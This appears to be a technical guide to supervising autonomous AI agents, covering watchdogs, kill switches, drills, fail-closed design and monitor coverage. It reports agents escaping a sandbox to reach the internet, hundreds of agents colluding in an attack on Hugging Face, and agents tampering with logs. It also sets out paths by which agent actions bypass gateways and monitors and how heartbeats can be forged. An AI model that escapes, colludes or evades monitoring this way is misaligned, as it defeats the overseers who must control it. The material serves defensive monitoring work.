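Control Room's clock starts when somebody orders a stop. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, seven weeks before the announcement, shows how much time can pass before that. During a training run, an agent reached a public chatbot service from an environment that should have had no internet access. Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה* reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within about 15 minutes, and people began to review the alert about three minutes later. A mechanism that should have halted the run automatically did not trigger, and the run continued until a staff member stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the detection.

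OpenAI already required responders to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, The Next Web (2026) reported in early September. Under that rule, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier.

| Way of stopping | Time from detection to stop |
|---|---|
| Monitor orders the stop, Control Room carries it out | At most 35 seconds |
| People apply the 30-minute rule, Control Room carries out the stop | About half an hour |
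| What happened in September | About two and a half hours |

The first two rows are calculated on the assumption that every part works, which was not true in September. They still show that reducing the 35 seconds to zero would matter much less than ensuring that an alert leads to an order. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute stopped a set of evaluations and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to OpenAI, whose models it was testing.

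OpenAI did not resume the affected run, even though the training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and let testers attack it. The pause lasted until 1 October.

### Automatic stops, human decisions and steering

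An automatic stop is fast but sometimes wrong, and a simple calculation shows when it is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the alarm is correct, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and W the cost of interrupting a healthy agent. Stopping is the better choice on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W ÷ (H + W).

Suppose stopping the agent by mistake wastes a night's work and costs the operator $200. If the agent may be looping and could waste another $10, the watchdog should stop it only if the alarm is at least 95% likely to be correct. If the agent may be using a stolen key that could cause $50,000 of damage, a 0.4% chance is enough. These estimates are rough, but the two thresholds are so far apart that even large errors would rarely change the decision. Pausing the agent reduces the loss from a false alarm because the agent can resume its work, so a pause is a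 good automatic response when a person can review it soon.

People can recognise harmless explanations that no rule anticipated, but they are slow. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. People also become careless when a system asks them too often. A NIST blog post of August 2026, summarized in @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, compares constant requests for approval to login prompts that users learn to accept by reflex. The post suggests defining the permitted actions in advance and stopping the agent when it goes beyond them. A watchdog works the same way, and it leaves the person with a few decisions that need thought.

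False alarms waste work, and operators may switch off a safeguard that constantly interrupts them. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI deliberately made its first controls for one internal model conservative, then adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Starting with conservative controls is sensible for severe risks. For an ordinary loop, an operator can start with alerts alone and let the watchdog act automatically once the alerts have proved accurate.

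Large stops disrupt work even when they are justified. OpenAI wrote in August that tightening its research environments after the July break-in at Hugging Face had brought great cost and delay. It first paused its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. An organisation that can't tell which agents an incident affects may have to stop all of them. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns of such excessive suspensions and recommends better observation and containment as the remedy. A job identifier also helps, because it makes it possible to stop a single job.

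Steering, in which the controller tells the agent to change course, loses the least work. But the agent's model has to understand and follow the message, so steering works poorly against tampering or with an agent that already ignores its instructions. It suits an agent that has lost its way, though even then the benefit may be small, since the agents that ToolPulse prompted often changed their approach without fixing more bugs. Prompting before stopping, as the controller by Li, Xu and colleagues does, limits both the lost work and the drawbacks of waiting.

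### What US agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents. The document calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for it. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents on long tasks with little supervision, but it can also apply to companies that deploy them.

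The practices favour automatic shutdown. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the operator's systems should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents, since these may have the same fault. It says staff should then revoke the credentials the agent accessed, rebuild any environment it compromised, and remove anything it left behind that could restart it or reopen its access. On the overnight server, that last step means searching for scheduled jobs, changed start-up files and new login keys.

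The agencies also want a shutdown policy for failures of the safeguards themselves. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this covers control failures, monitor outages and tampering with a monitor. An operator who follows this advice treats a silent watchdog as a reason to stop the agent, even if the agent appears healthy.

Logs should be tamper-resistant, timestamped, and detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct what the agent did. The practices also include keeping a record of actions that a safeguard refused. Twenty refused attempts to write to the grading script, for example, reveal a problem that checking the unchanged file would miss. The overnight gateway and watchdog can each write a log under its own account and send a copy to another computer.

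Before a restart, the operator should rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. National Law Review also mentions replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it. OpenAI's September failure is a good argument for this step, because an automatic stop that nobody has tested may not trigger in an emergency.

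The practices define a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. That excludes cases where an attacker takes over the agent through hidden text in a file. A watchdog's first response should be the same in both cases, because it can't wait until the cause is known. In the TechRadar article, an executive of the security company Mitiga also objects that the practices tell operators to monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts on other companies' systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this view, but records kept on those outside systems are valuable because the agent can't write them.

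### Commercial kill switches and stand-down drills

Some security products offer a "kill switch" for agents. Most work at a single level. LoopGuard, for example, pauses a process on one computer, while other products disable an agent's account and cancel its access tokens. Disabling the account can cut off many connected services at once, but it doesn't end the agent's local processes. These products also can't cancel keys from issuers they aren't connected to, or stop agents that nobody registered with them. A buyer should ask which of the six responses a product carries out and how it confirms that each one worked.

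Confidence in finding a rogue agent is a poor guide to how quickly a team can tell what it has affected. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, a company that sells monitoring software. About 90% were confident they could find a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know within minutes how much it had affected.

A *stand-down drill* replaces this confidence with a test. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as a check that an agent, once told to stop, can no longer access systems and is no longer doing anything. The overnight operator can run one in a few minutes:

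1. Start a harmless agent under the real agent's account, and have it launch a long test, a background process that outlives its parent and a slow model call.
2. Trigger the alarm itself, for example by changing a dummy protected file, so that the drill covers the step that failed at OpenAI in September.
3. Measure the time until the control group is empty and the gateway refuses a new call.
4. Try each of the agent's keys from another computer, and confirm that the issuer rejects it.
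5. Wait ten minutes to see whether anything restarts.

According to the article, drills must include agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. In the July incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An operator with ten parallel workers should therefore stop all ten in the drill, then stop just one and check that the other nine don't restart it or take over its task.

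## What can a watchdog miss, and who watches the watchdog?

A watchdog can let harm through in two ways. It may work as designed while the agent does damage that none of its checks measures. Or it may crash, or run with the wrong settings, while the operator believes the agent is supervised. Adding checks helps with the first problem, but the second requires something outside the watchdog to detect the failure, and a rule for what happens to the agent until the watchdog is working again.

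### Harm within every limit

Suppose the operator gives the overnight agent another job, removing duplicate entries from a customer database that a hosting company runs. The agent misreads the matching rule and deletes the entries for 400 real customers. The harness sends every heartbeat, memory stays under 1 GiB, the model calls cost $2, the three protected files don't change, and the number of entries left to process falls steadily. Every check passes, including the progress check, because none of them uses information about which customers are real.

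An experiment on supercomputer software produced the same result by accident. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) gave 16 supervised agents the task of measuring the pressure of a simulated fluid, each at a different temperature. Three of them also followed instructions Metere had planted and attempted forbidden launches, all of which the system refused. All 16 kept their permission to run throughout, and every simulation they ran was within the rules, but only five reported a pressure within 1% of the correct value. In an earlier run with a vaguer prompt, 12 agents ran the simulation with its default settings, and none of the 16 got the right answer. The agents used a small model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes, but the supervisor would be no better at finding those that remained. Metere found the errors by recalculating each result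 from the simulation's log.

These checks have to fit the task. For the database, the operator could have a person review a sample after the first 50 deletions, which would limit the damage to 50 customers. The database could also mark entries as deleted and erase them only after 30 days.

### Other machines and online accounts

The deletions take place on the hosting company's computers. The overnight server only sends a few small network requests, which use almost no memory or processor time. The Mitiga executive's criticism that the US agencies' practices leave out accounts and access tokens applies here. A token usually works from any computer, so if the agent starts a job in the cloud and passes the token on, nothing on the overnight server records what that job does.

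The service that receives the requests can record them all, whatever machine they come from. Its log typically shows the token used for each request, the time, and the entry changed. An agent with an ordinary token can't edit that log. This matters because the agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

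Such a log identifies tokens, not agents, so each agent needs its own token. It also records a deletion only after it has happened. The watchdog could read the log every minute with a read-only token and have the gateway refuse further calls if the number of deletions is unusually high. This is a fifth check, and the operator has to set it up separately for every service the agent uses.

### Measuring which actions a control checks

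Operators can measure how much of an agent's activity a safeguard examines. *guardscope* does this for controls that judge individual actions, such as gateways. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including a request to a remote tool, a file operation by the harness itself and a job the agent hands to a scheduler. An action counts as *checked* if it passes through the control, *prevented* if something else blocks it, such as a network filter, and *bypassed* otherwise.

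On paper, coverage depends on where the control sits. The counts below leave out paths whose outcome depends on the details of an installation.

| Position of the control | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway for remote and local tools | 3 | The full request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
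| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

A gateway can identify which customer a request would delete, but it handles few of the 15 paths. A control in the kernel covers nearly all of them, but it can't identify the tool or session an operation belongs to. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so adding a gateway to the harness's own checks doesn't help with those. Yet most of the existing systems the study classified work outside the kernel, and gateways are the largest group.

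The researchers then tested real software by replaying 15 fixed actions through an agent harness called Pi, without a model, so that every run was the same. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the gateway, and a system called ActPlane was the kernel control. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what really happened.

Together, the gateway and Pi's permission checks covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes and new processes, took effect unchecked. ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of those seven, but missed the eighth because of a documented gap in what it monitors. It also missed all seven tool calls, because a kernel control covers only the operations for which its developers have written a hook. The two sets of controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions between them, though the study did not run them together.

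The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than testing. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a watchdog makes the right decision. A gateway that examines the request to delete a real customer and then allows it still counts as having checked that action.

This problem only partly affects the overnight watchdog because it compares states, regardless of how a change was made. For everything else, the operator can use the same method by performing one harmless action of each kind from the agent's account, then checking for it in the logs of the gateway, the watchdog and any outside service. An action missing from all of these logs shows a gap in monitoring.

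### Agents that nobody registered

A watchdog supervises only the agents on its list. If a colleague starts a second agent on a laptop with a personal key, the overnight watchdog will keep reporting no problems.

This also happens in organisations with a dedicated monitoring system. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, carried out for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that the monitoring system could examine roughly 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong. The estimate is for the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and does not cover whether the system would have recognised misbehaviour in the traffic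 it examined.

Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports that this range applies to traffic through OpenAI's general programming interface and is quite uncertain. For Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had earlier put the share of traffic outside its monitoring at less than 0.1%, mostly in custom-built or local setups. The figures may not count the same traffic, but they are consistent with one standard tool being easier to monitor than the many programs that teams write for themselves.

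To find unregistered agents, an operator needs a record that doesn't depend on registration, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill shows usage on a key with no registered agent, the operator should ask the key's owner what is using it.

### When the watchdog itself fails

A crash is the easiest failure to detect, because the watchdog goes silent. The others leave it running and sending heartbeats.

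| Failure | Watchdog's heartbeat | What can reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | Missing | Any program or person expecting the heartbeat |
| Wrong settings | Normal | A test that should raise an alarm |
| Bug | Usually normal | The same test, and a reading of the code |
| Compromised operator | Normal | A second person, and logs that the operator can't change |

Settings can be wrong from the start, as when someone types $200 instead of $20, or become wrong later, even through a routine update. In the *guardscope* tests, ActPlane's kernel programs failed to load on two of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. A watchdog built on such programs could stop monitoring after an update while its main process kept running. To guard against this, the researchers attempted one forbidden action before each test and continued only if the control blocked it and the log recorded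 the block. The overnight watchdog can run the same check every hour by trying to alter a dummy protected file.

Metere reports many bugs in his own supervisor. At one point its launch check counted a job of 64 processes as two. In an early version, 15 simulation processes kept running after their supervisors ended, though they should have ended together. Twelve more defects appeared only when he moved from simulated security devices to a real one. He fixed all of these, but he found many of them only through live attacks and failures. A watchdog that has only supervised healthy agents has had little testing of the code that handles failing ones.

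If an attacker controls the operator's account, the watchdog will accept the attacker's commands as valid. In one of Metere's tests, an attacker controlling the operator's browser issued a command within the permitted bounds. The system detected the misuse and closed the session, but the command had already taken effect. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock could prevent this for the few commands that matter most.

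### Supervising the supervisor

On the overnight server, systemd can supervise the watchdog through heartbeats, as it does the harness, and the hardware timer supervises systemd. The watchdog should send each heartbeat only after completing a full round of checks.

The gateway and the watchdog can also exchange heartbeats. If the gateway's heartbeats stop, the watchdog pauses the agent, and if the watchdog's heartbeats stop, the gateway refuses model calls. This works well when one of them crashes, but if only the connection between them breaks, each will treat the other as crashed and stop a healthy agent.

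A pair also gives little protection against a failure that affects both. Suppose each program is down 0.1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for

0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 32 seconds a year.

If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both programs, such as a full disk or a bad update, the figure rises to about 53 minutes. Giving the two programs different machines, code and update times therefore helps more than adding a third program of the same kind.

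Each added supervisor can also fail, so a chain of supervisors has to end in a person or in something that people can test completely. A hardware timer works well as the last supervisor because it follows a single rule. Gas Town's chain of AI supervisors likewise starts from an ordinary background program. But a simple supervisor detects only simple failures. A hardware timer can't detect that the watchdog is reading the wrong settings file, so it won't reset the server for that reason.

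A person can notice that kind of mistake if the watchdog sends a short report every morning, even when nothing went wrong, with the money spent, the peak memory, the number of checks completed and the result of the last test alarm. If the report doesn't arrive, or if it shows no checks since 2:00, the operator knows to look into it. For faster warning, a service outside the server can telephone the operator when an expected message doesn't arrive.

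### Fail closed or fail open

While the watchdog is down, a system either stops the agent (*fails closed*), as OpenAI's Control Room does, or lets it continue unsupervised (*fails open*).

Failing closed has a price even if the agent never misbehaves. A watchdog that is up 99.9% of the time is down for

0.001 × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.8 hours a year.

An agent that runs around the clock loses all of that time, so 100 such agents that depend on the same watchdog lose about 880 hours of work in total. Anyone who can crash the watchdog can also stop all the agents, so a fail-closed watchdog needs protection against overload as well as tampering.

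Failing open leaves the agents unsupervised for the same 8.8 hours. Those hours may well be riskier than average, because the agent may have caused the outage, for example by filling the disk. Failing closed is better when an unsupervised hour is likely to do more harm than an hour of lost work. The right choice can differ between checks. If the budget ledger is unavailable, the gateway should refuse calls, because nothing else limits spending. If only the loop detector has stopped, the agent can usually continue, because the gateway still limits what a loop can waste.

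A *lease*, which is permission that expires unless renewed, can prevent many of the interruptions caused by watchdog downtime. On the overnight server, the watchdog could send the gateway an all-clear every 30 seconds, and the gateway could refuse model calls once the latest all-clear is two minutes old. Suppose the year's 8.8 hours of downtime consist of 1,000 ten-second restarts and one six-hour outage. With the lease, the agent would keep running through all the restarts, which total about 2.8 hours. However, it could also run unsupervised for up to two minutes whenever the watchdog fails. The lease covers only model calls, so the operator should also have systemd stop the harness if the watchdog's service fails permanently.

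Pausing the agent instead of killing it further reduces the disruption from a false stop. In one test, Metere shut down part of the system that renewed leases for a simulation of 16 connected processes. All 16 paused about three seconds later. They resumed 1.3 seconds after the system came back, and the simulation finished normally.

### Monitors that report on themselves

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for agents to report their condition to a status server. Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, and the server marks it as unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which is 75 seconds for the overnight agent. Other programs can also report on an agent. If a monitor quarantines an agent, the agent can't lift the quarantine by reporting that it is healthy. A human operator's decision takes precedence over the monitor's.

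Monitors are also agents under this protocol, so they register and send heartbeats, and anyone who reads the status server can see when one goes silent. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a coordinating program then reduce the permissions of the agents that have lost their monitor until monitoring resumes. This is a useful compromise between failing open and failing closed. The overnight agent, for example, could still read files and run tests but not change the customer database.

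The protocol is a first draft that no experiments have tested. It relies on the status server to keep working and has no rule for what happens if the server fails, so the server also needs a supervisor. The registration message has no standard field for listing the agents a monitor covers, so the coordinating program has to get that list from somewhere else. An attacker who controls a monitor could also keep it sending perfect heartbeats, a problem Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge for agents in general.

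### Tether's verified policy engine

The Agent Status Protocol makes a silent monitor visible. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, address bugs in the monitor's rules, using mathematical proof. Tether judges each of an agent's shell commands before its effects become permanent:

1. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
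2. It records the command's calls to the kernel and translates them into a few basic actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
3. A policy engine compares these actions with the operator's rules and with what earlier commands did.
4. If the rules allow everything, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The record of earlier commands matters because a harmless command can become harmful later. In an example from the paper, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the file and then tries the same upload again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because copying in the inventory made the report confidential.

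Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs. They proved, for instance, that a refused action leaves the engine's records unchanged and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the verdict. Operators can also prove that their own rules satisfy a general requirement, such as blocking network access after a command has read a secret file.

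Tether was tested on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, one with 199 attacks and 218 harmless runs and the other with 145 attacks and 1,372 harmless runs. Among the runs it could fully trace, Tether blocked every attack. It also wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on the first benchmark and 5.0% on the second. If errors were independent, an operator running 20 harmless tasks overnight at the higher rate would have about a 64% chance of at least one being wrongly blocked. Some of these errors occur because Tether is deliberately cautious. For example, when a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as if it may contain data from the first.

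The perfect score excludes two kinds of runs. In the first, the agent used something Tether can't trace in detail, such as a database or a background service. Tether can block all access to these, but it can't separate good requests from bad ones. In the second, the attack broke no rule about files or networks and was harmful only because of its meaning. Deleting 400 real customers' records would fall into both groups.

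The proofs also cover only the policy engine. Step 2, the translation from kernel calls to basic actions, is ordinary software that Sistla and colleagues checked with large numbers of generated tests. If the translation is wrong, the engine will correctly apply the policy to the wrong actions. Sistla and colleagues also assume that the kernel, the file-system copy, the network filter and Lean itself work as intended.

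### Heartbeats signed by hardware

An attacker who takes over a computer can usually forge any heartbeat that its software sends. Metere's design for supercomputers guards against this with a small USB device, sold by his company Enclawed, that contains a secret signing key. The key never leaves the device. Supervision then works as follows:

1. A supervisor program starts each process of a job and regularly has the device sign a heartbeat, which also states whether the device has detected tampering.
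2. Several coordinator programs verify the signature. If enough of them agree, they grant the process a lease of a few seconds.
3. The supervisor counts down the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin. It therefore stops the process before any coordinator considers the lease expired.
4. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process and everything the process started. If the device reports tampering, it kills them.

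The agreement in step 2 prevents a single compromised coordinator from keeping a job alive, but it also affects availability. With two coordinators, both must sign. If each works 99.9% of the time, the job loses about 17.5 hours a year, twice as much as with a single watchdog. With four, any three are enough, and the loss falls to about three minutes a year if they fail independently.

Metere tested the system in twelve scenarios, including one without any attack, and all twelve ended as he had specified beforehand. For example, replaying 623 old heartbeats renewed no leases. In another test, he disconnected the device during a job with 16 processes, and the supervisors killed all of them, the first after 0.3 seconds. Supervision added about three seconds to a job's start-up and did not measurably slow the calculation.

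All of this was tested on one computer with one device, using attacks that followed fixed scripts. The design relies on nobody being able to extract the key or tamper with the device undetected. It also has a gap that the overnight server doesn't. The supervisor runs under the same account as the job to avoid needing administrator rights, so the job can stop it. The process then continues without a lease, which will appear in the coordinators' records, but nothing pauses it. Metere notes that a separate account would solve the problem but would require the extra privileges he wanted to avoid.

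The device can also cause false stops. It signs only about 20 messages a second, and when about 28 processes had to renew their leases at once, eight paused for about a second because their requests had waited too long. A single server with one agent would gain little from such a device, because a separate account already keeps the agent from sending messages as the watchdog. The device is more useful when one watchdog has to trust reports from many computers, any of which an attacker might control.
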